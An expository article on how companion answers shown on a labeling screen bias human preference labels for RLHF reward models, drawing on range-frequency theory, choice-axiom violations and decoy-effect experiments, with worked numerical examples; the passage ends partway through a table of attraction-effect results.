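# How the set of answers shown together biases human preference labels

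## How preference labels are collected and what reward models assume

Preference labels record which AI outputs people judge to be better. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model toward answers that people favor. The labelers are usually paid contractors, sometimes ordinary users, and they seldom judge an answer entirely by itself. A typical screen shows two or more answers to the same question, and a labeler works through many screens in a session. The items that a labeler sees together, on one screen or in one batch, form a *presentation set*. The item under study is the *target*, and the other items in the set are its *companions*. A *set effect* is a change in the target's label caused by a change in its companions.

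Set effects matter because developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores each answer without accounting for the other answers the labeler saw. Psychologists and marketing researchers were measuring how surrounding items influence human judgment decades before chatbots existed, but their results alone cannot establish whether, or how strongly, the same influence affects the data used to train reward models.

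### One label, from prompt to policy update

OpenAI's pipeline for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is among the best documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes it step by step. Given a prompt, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, the language model generates several responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. One of about 40 contractors then ranks four to nine of these responses.

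Software then breaks the ranking into pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model without its final word-predicting layer and outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training raises the number for the preferred member of each pair relative to the other. The InstructGPT team noticed that pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When they shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together in one training step. The loss for each pair still contains only the two scores in that pair, not those of the other responses on the labeler's screen.

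In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. No labeler takes part. To keep the policy close to the starting model, developers subtract a penalty for departing from it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the policy that best balances score against penalty. This policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A small β makes the policy very sensitive to small differences in score.

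Less is publicly known about current practice. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline and notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to produce it. Developers also use AI judges alongside people but do not publish the proportions. Papers from 2019 to 2022 therefore remain some of the clearest public accounts of what labelers were shown.

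### Label formats

In a *pointwise* format, the labeler judges one response, such as on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. Some training methods use good-or-bad labels directly. For methods that need pairs, a developer can convert the ratings, as was done with the UltraFeedback dataset by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

In a *pairwise* format, annotators choose the better of two responses, often using a scale to rate how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no tie option. Most of this detail is discarded before training. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, kept only the sign of each comparison score, so slight and strong preferences for a response received the same label. It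 treated ties as 50% labels.

*K-wise* formats show K responses and ask the labeler to choose the best or rank them all. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used four-way comparisons, and the InstructGPT team adopted rankings to collect comparisons faster. Image generators such as Midjourney gather K-wise labels in everyday use by showing several pictures and recording which one the user selects.

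In every format, a choice is a relative judgment. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the responses shown may be wrong.

### From win rates to scores

To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. Statisticians have applied the same formula to college sports, wine tasting and journal citations, among the many uses that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) lists. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to a prompt, then

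P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

If labelers prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, the odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3. The formula takes the logarithm of the odds to get the score gap: r(A) − r(B) = ln(7/3), about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% win rate gives ln 9, about 2.20. Only the gap has meaning, so scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 100.85 and 100. With β at 0.1, a gap of ln(7/3) multiplies the policy's odds of producing A rather than B by (7/3) to the tenth power, roughly 4,800.

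The logit model generalizes the Bradley-Terry formula from two items to K. The probability of choosing A from a set is exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over every item in the set. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) present one derivation in *RLHF and IIA*. Everyone shares the same base scores, each person adds an independent random amount to every item, drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and each person picks the item with the highest total. For full rankings, the Plackett-Luce model applies the logit formula repeatedly, first to the choice of the best item, then to the choice of the best among those that remain, and so on.

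If a third response C with the same score as B is added to A and B, the weights are 7/3, 1 and 1, so the logit model gives A a 54% share and the other two 23% each. A's share has fallen from 70%, but A is still 7/3 times as likely to be chosen as B. Using the model therefore means making the strong assumption that people's choices keep this ratio when C is added.

### Two assumptions about added options

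*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the principle that the ratio of two items' choice probabilities does not depend on which other items are offered. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) traces the principle to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959 and the best-known counterexample to Gérard Debreu in 1960. In the counterexample's familiar form, a traveler who can go by red bus or by some other means is then also offered a blue bus.

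Xu and colleagues give an example in which half of a population likes dogs, half likes cats, and a model has to guess a random person's favorite. When the options are "dog" and "cat", choices split evenly. Adding "feline", a *clone* (near-duplicate) of "cat", divides the cat lovers between two words for the same animal, while dog lovers still choose "dog". The shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2. This violates IIA even though everyone still chooses their favorite animal. A logit model with equal scores for the three words would predict 1/3 for each, which is too low for "dog". Because text is full of near-duplicates, Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences between messages do not satisfy IIA. They also show that a reward model that assumes IIA can learn the reverse of what most labelers prefer when sets hold four responses instead of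 two.

*Regularity* is a weaker condition. It requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), a paper on how travelers choose routes, states the condition formally and notes that the standard logit model satisfies it. The pet example also satisfies it, since "dog" stays at 1/2 and "cat" falls. In a hypothetical case that violates regularity, the misspelling "dgo" replaces "feline" and nobody picks it, but the correctly spelled "dog" looks better beside it and rises to 60%.

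| Words on offer | dog | cat | Added word | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 50% | 50% | none | baseline | baseline |
| dog, cat, feline (equal-score logit model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | holds | holds |
| dog, cat, feline (dog lovers and cat lovers) | 50% | 25% | 25% | fails | holds |
| dog, cat, "dgo" (invented figures) | 60% | 40% | 0% | fails | fails |

Any violation of regularity also violates IIA, because under IIA a new option can only shrink the existing shares in proportion. A population with stable but varied tastes can violate IIA without violating regularity. A rise in an item's share, however, suggests that the added option has changed how people judge the existing items. The classic cause is a *decoy*, an option that is worse than one item in every respect but not worse than that item's rival in every respect.

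### Three routes from companions to labels

A same-screen effect occurs when the other answers on the screen change the labeler's judgment itself. Decoys have this effect on choices. In ratings, labelers may score a middling answer higher when it appears with two bad answers than with two good ones. Range-frequency theory, an account of judgment from psychophysics, describes this pattern mathematically.

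Sequence effects come from items the labeler saw earlier in the batch. After reading ten poor answers, a labeler may rate an average one more generously, or may keep giving low marks out of habit. Showing one response at a time removes the other answers from the screen but does not remove these effects. Sequence effects conflict with the assumption that preferences are independent across pairs, which is separate from IIA and which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes among the Bradley-Terry assumptions. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, in a list of conditions that real labeling fails to meet, notes that preferences drift during labeling and depend on context and framing.

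Dataset composition can shape rewards even when every labeler is perfectly consistent, because the same mediocre answer is labeled "chosen" against weak answers and "rejected" against strong ones. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes a common method in which a judge, assumed never to err, picks the best of N sampled responses, which is then paired with a rejected response. In the version with an exact solution, the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same model, and the learned score is the logarithm of how often a response appears as the winner relative to how often the model produces it.

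When no single response is very probable, that score comes to (N−1) ln F plus a constant, where F is the fraction of the model's responses that the given response equals or beats. The score gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is therefore (N−1) ln(0.9/0.5), which is 0.59 for N = 2, 1.76 for N = 4 and 4.11 for N = 8. The two responses are always ranked correctly, but the size of the gap depends on how many candidates the developer samples. It also depends on which candidates are sampled, because F counts the responses below each one, so the gap widens when more of the model's output falls between the two in quality. In more common recipes, the rejected response comes from the same N candidates. There is then no exact solution, but for reward models with bounded scores, the learned gaps approach those of the independent-draw versions as N grows.

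### Position bias, length bias and random noise

Position bias and length bias are better known than set effects. Position bias is a preference for a response because of where it appears on the screen, such as on the left. Length bias is a preference for a response because it is long; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a labeler may take a longer response to be more helpful. An experimenter can separate these biases from set effects by changing one thing at a time. Moving the same responses to different positions reveals position bias, and padding the target while leaving the other responses unchanged reveals length bias. A set effect appears when the target keeps its wording and position and only the other responses change. Random ordering, which the OpenAI researchers used in their 2019 evaluations, balances out position but doesn't change which responses are shown together.

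Labels are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Collecting more labels reduces the error from this noise. If the true win rate is 70%, the standard error of an estimate is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 independent labels and under half a point with 10,000. More labels don't correct for careless clicks, since reversing a random 10% of labels lowers a 70% win rate to 66% however many there are. But if fewer than half of the labels are reversed at random, the estimate only moves toward 50%, and the better response still comes out ahead.

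A systematic set effect does not shrink in this way. Suppose the answers usually shown with A make it look worse and lower its win rate against B from 70% to 60%. Ten thousand labels then estimate that 60% very precisely, and the score gap settles at ln(6/4), about 0.41, instead of 0.85. With β at 0.1, A's advantage in the policy's odds falls from a factor of roughly 4,800 to about 58, and a stronger effect could push the win rate below one half and reverse the order. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores that come closest to the preference probabilities recorded in the data, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. More labels therefore bring the reward model closer to what labelers recorded under the sets they saw, which may differ from what they would have recorded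 under other sets.

How responses are grouped on a screen therefore matters a great deal. If each response appears with a new random mix of others, much of their influence varies from screen to screen and behaves like noise. If responses of one style regularly appear beside the same kind of response, the influence becomes part of that style's score. Agreement rates are poor at detecting this bias, because labelers who see the same set can all shift in the same direction and still agree with one another.

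## The same item rated differently in different sets

Most experiments on how the other items in a set affect an item's rating use things that an instrument can measure, such as squares, weights or glasses of lemonade. A square's size is fixed, so if people rate it "large" in one set and "medium" in another, the set must have caused the difference. Nobody can measure the quality of a chatbot answer this way, so the same effect is much harder to spot in preference labels. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci set out in papers in 1963 and 1965, is probably the best-supported description of the effect.

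### The range-frequency formula

According to the theory, a person who rates a set of items on a category scale has two habits, and they often conflict. One is to cut the distance between the lowest and the highest item into equal stretches, one for each category. The other is to use every category about equally often. The rating is a weighted average of what each habit would produce by itself:

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

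J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R, the range value, is the target's distance from the lowest item divided by the distance between the lowest and highest items. F, the frequency value, is the target's rank divided by N − 1, where N is the number of items and the lowest item has rank 0. The weight w lies between 0 and 1; experimenters usually find it close to 0.5, and it rises when the display draws attention to the extremes. Multiplying J by 6 and adding 1 converts it to a rating from 1 to 7.

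The habit of using categories equally often is the less obvious of the two. Suppose a person sees 25 squares in five sizes and rates their size from 1 to 5. From smallest to largest, the sizes have ten, seven, four, two and two squares. Someone who used each category five times would use up all the 1s and 2s on the smallest squares. The second-smallest size would then get five 3s and two 4s, an average of 3.29, which is above the middle of the scale even though three of the five sizes are larger.

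Suppose an answer has quality 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is 0.5. On a screen with answers of quality 10, 20, 30 and 90, its range value is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.625. Three of the four other answers are worse, so its frequency value is 3/4. J is the average of the two, 0.69, which is a rating of 5.1 on the seven-point scale. On a screen with answers of quality 10, 70, 80 and 90, its range value is still 0.625, but only one of the other answers is worse, so its frequency value is 1/4. J falls to 0.44 and the rating to 3.6, a drop of 1.5 points. The drop would be 3 points if w were 0, and the rating would not change if w were 1.

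### Numbers, squares and coins

Experimenters test the theory by comparing skewed sets. In a negatively skewed set, most items lie near the top of the range, and in a positively skewed set, most lie near the bottom. If both sets have the same extremes, an item in the middle has the same range value in each, but it ranks lower in the negatively skewed set, so the theory predicts a lower rating for it there. The average of all the ratings should still be higher in the negatively skewed set, because more of its items are high.

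Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* collects ten such comparisons from experiments published between 1960 and 1989. Raters used scales of five to nine categories, which Parducci converted to a common scale from 0 to 1. Both predictions held in all ten comparisons. The figures below cover five of them. Each figure is the result in the more negatively skewed set minus the result in the more positively skewed set.

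| What people rated | Year | Item near the middle of the range | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of numbers | 1960 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Size of squares | 1963 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Number of dots | 1963 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Sweetness of drinks | 1979 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Pleasantness of facial expressions | 1989 | −0.19 | +0.06 |

The largest shift in the table is for numbers, even though people can read them exactly. On a seven-point scale, the drop for numbers would be 2.5 points. Skew changed the average rating most in a 1971 experiment with squares and a six-category scale. The average moved by more than a quarter of the scale, and the middle square's rating moved almost as far in the opposite direction.

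In Parducci's 1968 money experiment, participants turned over one of three cards on each trial, "won" the sum on it and rated the win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). All three cards carried the same sum, so the participant's choice made no difference. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, with larger sums more frequent, and another won between 7 and 27 cents, with smaller sums more frequent. Both groups averaged 14 cents per trial. The first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second group's 3.4, and none of the 30 people in the second group had an average as high as 4.5.

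The formula predicts these averages closely. Across a whole set, frequency values always average one half, because ranks are evenly spaced. Range values average one half plus the distance between the set's mean and its midpoint, divided by the range. The average judgment is therefore

average J = 0.5 + w(mean − midpoint)/range.

For wins of 1 to 21 cents, the midpoint is 11. With w at 0.5, the formula gives 0.575, or about 4.5 on the seven-point scale. For wins of 7 to 27 cents, the midpoint is 17 and the formula gives about 3.5 on the same scale.

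Under the formula, the average rating depends on how quality is spread within the set, not on how high it is overall. Adding ten points of quality to every answer on a screen leaves every R and F unchanged. If labelers followed the formula exactly, a developer who improved a model evenly between two rounds of labeling would see no improvement in the ratings.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, used a layout closer to that of a labeling screen. They printed eleven dot patterns on each sheet and asked students how dark each pattern was. Six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, appeared on every sheet in the same positions. The other five were all light on some sheets (14 to 23 dots) and fairly dark on others (47 to 77 dots). The 40-dot pattern was therefore the ninth lightest on sheets with the five light patterns and the fourth lightest on sheets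 with the five darker ones.

The other patterns on a sheet changed the gaps between ratings as well as their height. Going from 12 to 18 dots is the same proportional increase as going from 60 to 90. Ratings rose more over the lower step on the sheets with extra light patterns, and more over the upper step on the sheets with extra dark patterns. This fits the frequency habit, since three of the extra light patterns fell between 12 and 18 dots, and three of the extra dark ones between 60 and 90.

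The effect was still large when students used a finer scale, from 1 to 100. It also appeared when they compared each pattern with a reference pattern and chose their own number for how many times as dark it was. These numbers were much higher when the examples in the instructions went up to 900 than when they stopped at 300.

### Which reward data the effect would damage

None of these experiments used chatbot answers. The closest applications of the formula concern satisfaction. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* applies it to payments and cites earlier studies of tips, wages and judgments of personality that support it. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' ratings of their universities. The consequences for reward data are therefore inferred from the formula, and the figures in this part are calculated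 rather than measured.

Comparisons between answers on the same screen are the least affected. If the answers differ on a single dimension, a better answer has both a higher range value and a higher frequency value than a worse one, so the formula never reverses their order. A labeler who followed the formula exactly would rank all K answers correctly and so choose the better answer in every pair. In that case, the bias would not affect developers who train only on these choices, as the InstructGPT team did.

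Ratings from different screens can put a worse answer above a better one. In the example above, the answer of quality 60 gets a rating of 5.1 when shown with mostly poor answers. On the screen with mostly good answers, the answer of quality 70 has a range value of 0.75 and a frequency value of 0.5, which gives a rating of 4.75. If all these answers respond to one prompt and a developer pools the ratings to make pairs, the answer of quality 60 is labeled "chosen" and the answer of quality 70 "rejected". Averaging more ratings would not help if each answer were always shown with the same other answers.

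Reducing the ratings to good-or-bad labels does not help either. If labelers give a thumbs up to anything above the middle of the scale, the answer of quality 60 gets a thumbs up on one screen (0.69) and a thumbs down on the other (0.44). A choice between two answers also has only two possible values, but it avoids this problem because both answers come from the same screen. Parducci similarly distinguishes pleasure from preference. People may prefer every outcome in one set to every outcome in another and still, on average, rate the outcomes in the worse set as more satisfying.

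The set of answers shown distorts preference strengths even within a single screen. WebGPT discarded these strengths, but others use them, for example by requiring the reward model to separate two answers by a wider margin when the labeler's ratings are further apart. If two answers of quality 50 and 60 appear alone, they are the lowest and highest in the set, so their judgments are 0 and 1, a difference of the whole scale. Adding answers of quality 0 and 100 changes their range values to 0.5 and 0.6 and their frequency values to 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging these gives judgments of 0.42 and 0.63. The order is unchanged, but the difference is now about 0.22, less than a quarter of what it was.

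If a reward model learned these differences as score gaps, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the policy's odds of producing the better answer by about 22,000 in one case and about 9 in the other.

Labelers are unlikely to give a 1 and a 7 to two answers of nearly equal quality. They remember other answers, and in Parducci's theory remembered items also belong to the set. A labeler who has read one terrible and one superb answer earlier in the day may treat two middling answers on a screen as part of a set of four. Counting remembered answers softens the theory's most extreme predictions. It also means that a record of what was on the screen may omit some of the answers the labeler was comparing.

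Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, describe a 1963 experiment that shows how much people's own experience affects their judgments. People were asked at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten said 36 on average, college students said 41, and people in their seventies said 49. Two labelers could presumably disagree about the same set of answers because they have different experience of chatbots.

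### Averages, ranks and extremes

Parducci developed his theory in opposition to adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson proposed in 1947. In Helson's theory, people judge each item by its distance from a single reference point, the adaptation level, and an item at that level seems average. The adaptation level is a weighted average of the items in the set, any reference item that the experimenter points out, and the person's earlier relevant experience. Birnbaum and Rouvere interpret *anchoring*, the pull of an earlier item or value on a later judgment, as a simplified version of the same idea that leaves out experience from before the task.

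For the answer of quality 60, both theories predict a lower rating on the better screen, where the average quality is 62 instead of 42. Their predictions differ when the average stays the same but the item's rank changes. The sets {0, 40, 50, 60, 100} and {0, 20, 60, 70, 100} both average 50, so adaptation-level theory predicts the same rating for the item of quality 60 in each. Range-frequency theory, with w at 0.5, predicts a rating of 0.675 in the first set and 0.55 in the second.

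They also disagree about the effect of spread. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* points out that spreading the items further apart around the same average doesn't change the adaptation level. In the simplest version of Helson's theory, the other answers on a screen therefore shift all the ratings up or down together. The difference between two answers stays the same, so the margins a developer uses would not be distorted.

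Birnbaum and Rouvere asked people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, given what others earned for the same work, and compared six theories. Changing the lowest and highest salaries changed the slope of the curve relating satisfaction to pay, so the gap between the ratings of the same two salaries also changed. This result counts against *decision by sampling*, a theory in which only a salary's rank matters.

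When the experimenters kept the highest and lowest salaries the same but changed where the others clustered, the rating curves for the different sets crossed twice. A salary's rank within its set easily explains this, but four of the theories could not. These included Helson's theory and *ensemble theory*, in which people compare a salary with the average and the nearer extreme. Only range-frequency theory fitted all the results.

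These are all examples of *contrast*, in which an item's rating moves away from the other items in the set. In *assimilation*, the rating moves toward them, which range-frequency theory in its basic form does not account for. Parducci, Douglas Wedell and Edward Geiselman reported a clear case in 1987. An unattractive face got higher ratings when it appeared next to an attractive one, but lower ratings when the attractive faces came earlier.

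Ratings can show contrast even when items appear side by side, and assimilation even when they appear in sequence. The dot patterns on Mellers and Birnbaum's sheets were all visible at once and still showed contrast, while in some experiments on weights and loudness, people's ratings drifted toward the item just before.

Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless offered an explanation that does not depend on layout. A companion produces assimilation if people use it to form their impression of the target, and contrast if they use it as a standard of comparison. In their experiment, people who had just thought about politicians in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, since the disgraced ones belong to that group, but trusted other individual politicians more. A labeler who spots an invented fact in one answer might trust the other answer less, on the assumption that the same model wrote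 both, or might find it more accurate by comparison. The theory does not predict which will happen on a given screen.

### Changed impressions or changed numbers

When an item's rating changes from one set to another, the other items may have changed the rater's impression of it, or only the number the rater gives to the same impression. Ratings of single items don't show which happened, so Mellers and Birnbaum gave the same sheets of dots to 80 other students and asked them to compare two patterns at a time, either by rating the difference in darkness from −90 to 90 or by estimating a ratio.

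In the ratings of single patterns, the difference between 12 and 18 dots was larger than the difference between 60 and 90 on one kind of sheet and smaller on the other. Students who compared pairs ranked the differences in nearly the same order on both kinds of sheet, and the darkness values that Mellers and Birnbaum estimated from those comparisons were also nearly the same. If the single ratings had reflected the students' impressions, the order of the two differences should have reversed in the pair comparisons too. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the other patterns on a sheet changed how students turned their impressions into numbers but did not change the impressions.

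If the same is true of chatbot answers, the damage is limited. The other answers on the screen would not affect the impressions labelers use to compare two answers, and someone who knew the whole set could in principle infer those impressions from the ratings. It would also be safer to ask labelers directly how much better one answer is than another, rather than subtract their ratings. Even then, only the order of the preference strengths would be reliable, because the numbers could still depend on the set.

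Changed impressions would do more harm because they could also distort choices between answers on the same screen. If showing two middling answers alongside very good and very bad ones made the middling answers seem more alike, labelers would pick the worse of the two more often. The better one might still win most comparisons, but the gap between their learned scores would shrink.

There is some evidence that the other items in a set affect more than how people use a rating scale. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes experiments in which people judged how similar colors were, without sorting them into categories. The perceived similarities changed when 90% of the colors came from one category instead of half. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* found that the values people remembered depended on how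 closely spaced the other values in the set were, although recalling a number involves no rating scale. Neither task is a judgment of quality, and memory may distort values that people perceived correctly. Still, these findings make it risky to assume that the result with dots holds everywhere.

The more serious exception comes from Mellers and Birnbaum's own final experiment, in which people compared or combined the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle. The range and spacing of the dots did change the underlying values. Darkness and size have no common unit, and Mellers and Birnbaum proposed that people compare the pattern's standing among the patterns with the circle's standing among the circles. Their everyday example is judging whether a salary is fair pay for a job.

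Choosing between chatbot answers often involves this kind of comparison, because one answer may be more accurate and another clearer. Suppose answer A scores 70 for accuracy and 50 for clarity, answer B scores 50 and 70, and a labeler weighs the two qualities equally. The screen also shows two other answers, which score 55 and 65 for accuracy and 0 and 100 for clarity. Under the range-frequency formula with w at 0.5, A's lead in accuracy equals the full length of the scale, while B's lead in clarity equals only 0.27 of it, so A wins. If the other two answers' accuracy and clarity scores are swapped, B wins.

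The labeler compares the same answers, A and B, with the same weights in both cases, but the recorded choice reverses. A developer who sees only that choice has no rating to correct. Some explanations of decoy effects rely on the same stretching and shrinking of ranges.

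## How a worse third option changes the choice

The reversed choice between answers A and B above came from a formula. Marketing researchers have observed similar shifts in people's choices, which they call the *attraction effect*, starting with an experiment in which almost nobody wanted the added option. The effect is fairly easy to produce when a few numbers describe each option. Since 2014, researchers have disagreed about whether it also occurs when people have to look, taste or read to judge the options, as labelers do with chatbot answers.

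### The 1982 experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Two numbers described each option, such as price and quality for a beer, or driving time and stars for a restaurant. Every choice included a target and a competitor, each better than the other on one attribute. The third option was a decoy that was worse than the target on one attribute and, in this experiment, could tie with it on the other.

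The table shows the four kinds of decoy, using beer as the example. The last column gives the average change in the target's share across all six product classes.

| Option | Price of a six-pack | Quality (0 to 100) | Change in target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Decoy of lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | +13 points |
| Decoy of much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | +13 points |
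| Decoy with a higher price | $2.20 | 50 | +4 points |
| Decoy with a higher price and lower quality | $2.20 | 40 | +8 points |

These figures come from comparing about 100 students who chose without a decoy to groups of 33 to 40 who chose with one. The target's share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and the average change across all 24 was a gain of 9.2 percentage points. The average gain was 16 points for television sets and 2 points for lotteries. About 2% of choices went to the decoy.

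Ninety-three students also made the same choices twice, first with the decoys present and then, two weeks later, without them. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 choices, and in 69 of those they picked the target when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller shift to students repeating their earlier choices.

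### Why fixed tastes cannot explain it

One car scored 100 for ride quality, comparable to a Rolls-Royce on the scale used, and got 27 miles per gallon. The other scored 80 and got 33 miles per gallon. When students chose between these two, 44% picked the first. When the set also included a decoy with the same ride quality as the first car but only 24 miles per gallon, 66% picked the first.

This violates IIA, because the ratio of the smoother car's share to the economical car's rose from 0.79 to at least 1.94. The dog and cat example showed that a mixture of fixed tastes can also violate IIA, but no such mixture can produce the car result. If every student had a fixed ranking of the three cars, adding the decoy might lead some to choose it, but no one who preferred the economical car would switch to the smoother one. The smoother car's share could then only stay at 44% or fall, as regularity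 requires. The 22-point rise is imprecise because the decoy group had only 38 students, but most of the other comparisons moved in the same direction.

The finding was surprising because, as late as 1977, Luce had described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

Castillo points out that researchers use "the attraction effect" for two different results, only one of which violates regularity. Some experiments compare a set that includes a decoy for A with one that includes a decoy for B, and never offer A and B alone. A difference between the two sets shows that the third option affects the choice, but not that adding it raised the share of A or B, as a violation of regularity requires.

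In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes a disproportionate share of choices from the options it resembles, as "feline" does from "cat". This violates IIA but not regularity. In the attraction effect, by contrast, the decoy usually resembles the target but raises the target's share.

In the *compromise effect*, an option gains when a new one makes it the middle of the set. Suppose buyers split evenly between a $1.80 beer of quality 50 and a $2.60 beer of quality 70, and the shop adds a $3.40 beer of quality 90. If the shares become 25%, 40% and 35%, the $2.60 beer has gained relative to the $1.80 beer, which violates IIA. Regularity still holds because the $2.60 beer's own share fell from 50% to 40%, but a rise above 50% would violate regularity as well as IIA. Huber and colleagues recount an older thought experiment in which a diner who never orders the most expensive dish may order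 that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one.

All three effects can occur outside shopping. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found them in a single perceptual task. For the attraction effect, students judged which of three rectangles was largest. Explanations based on money or on guesses about what other buyers like therefore cannot fully explain the effects.

### Three kinds of explanation

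The first kind of explanation comes from Parducci's work on ranges. With only the two beers, the competitor's lead of 20 quality points covers the whole range of quality. Adding a decoy of quality 40 widens that range to 30 points, so the same lead covers only two thirds of it. The target's price advantage of 80 cents still covers the whole range of prices, so the target looks better overall.

On this account, a decoy of quality 30 should help the target more, because the competitor's lead would then be only half the range. But both decoys raised the target's share by 13 points, and Huber and colleagues concluded that range alone could not explain their results.

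In 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson proposed a second explanation, that the decoy makes the target easier to justify. Choosing between the target and the competitor requires deciding how much money a given amount of quality is worth, but people can see that the target is better than the decoy without making that judgment. Someone who wants to avoid the hard comparison, or who expects to have to defend the choice, can pick the target for that reason.

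If the decoy gave students an easy reason to choose the target, that would explain why making the decoy much worse did not increase the effect. It could also explain why the decoy that was worse on both attributes added only 8 points, since students had to check two numbers to see that the target was better. But the decoy with the same quality and a higher price was just as easy to reject as the lower-quality ones, and it had the weakest effect. Neither explanation completely fits the 1982 results, and both processes may have contributed.

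The remaining explanations describe how people compare the options. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava set out a simple version in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*. A person compares the options two at a time and gives a point to each clear winner. The target beats the decoy and earns a point. The competitor ties with both the target and the decoy, because each option in those pairs is better in one respect. The target therefore wins with the only point. If the competitor also beats the decoy, it and the target have one point each, and the decoy has no effect.

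Decision field theory, which Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend extended to sets of several options in 2001, treats a choice as a race between running totals. At each moment the person attends to one attribute, and each option's total rises or falls according to how it compares with the others on that attribute. The first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. Each option also inhibits the others, more strongly the more they resemble it. In simplified form, the total for option i changes like this:

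new total(i) = s × old total(i) + current comparison(i) − sum over the other options j of c(i, j) × old total(j).

Here s, slightly below 1, is the fraction of the old total kept at each step, and c(i, j) is larger when options i and j are more similar. The decoy keeps losing to the target, so its total becomes negative. Subtracting c times this negative total raises the totals of the other options, especially those most similar to the decoy. If the decoy's total is −2 and c is 0.1 for the target and 0.01 for the more distant competitor, the target gains 0.2 at that step and the competitor gains 0.02. Over many steps, this difference shifts the choice toward the target.

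The same theory can also produce the similarity effect. Two similar options both do well when attention is on their shared strength, so they split the choices made at those moments. Rival models also reproduce the attraction effect, some by assuming that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. A model's good fit to people's choices is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism.

Layout can change how strongly a third option affects the choice. *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics* (Trendl, 2019) describes an experiment in which Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen changed only how the options were displayed. The attraction and compromise effects were stronger when the format encouraged people to compare all the options one attribute at a time, while the similarity effect was stronger when it encouraged them to consider each option as a whole.

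### The dispute over realistic options

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly every demonstration of the attraction effect had described the options with a small grid of numbers. They ran 38 studies. In 19 of these, people chose between options such as drinks and jelly beans they had tasted, hotel rooms shown in photographs, or films with short descriptions. None of the 19 produced a significant attraction effect.

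They then kept the options the same, or nearly the same, and changed how an attribute appeared. The table gives the target's share in these tests and in one restaurant test that used only words.

| Choice | How the attribute appeared | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, larger prizes | Chance of winning as a number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, larger prizes | Chance as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
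| Gambles, smaller prizes | Chance of winning as a number | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | Chance as a shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | Quality as a number | 26% | 56% |
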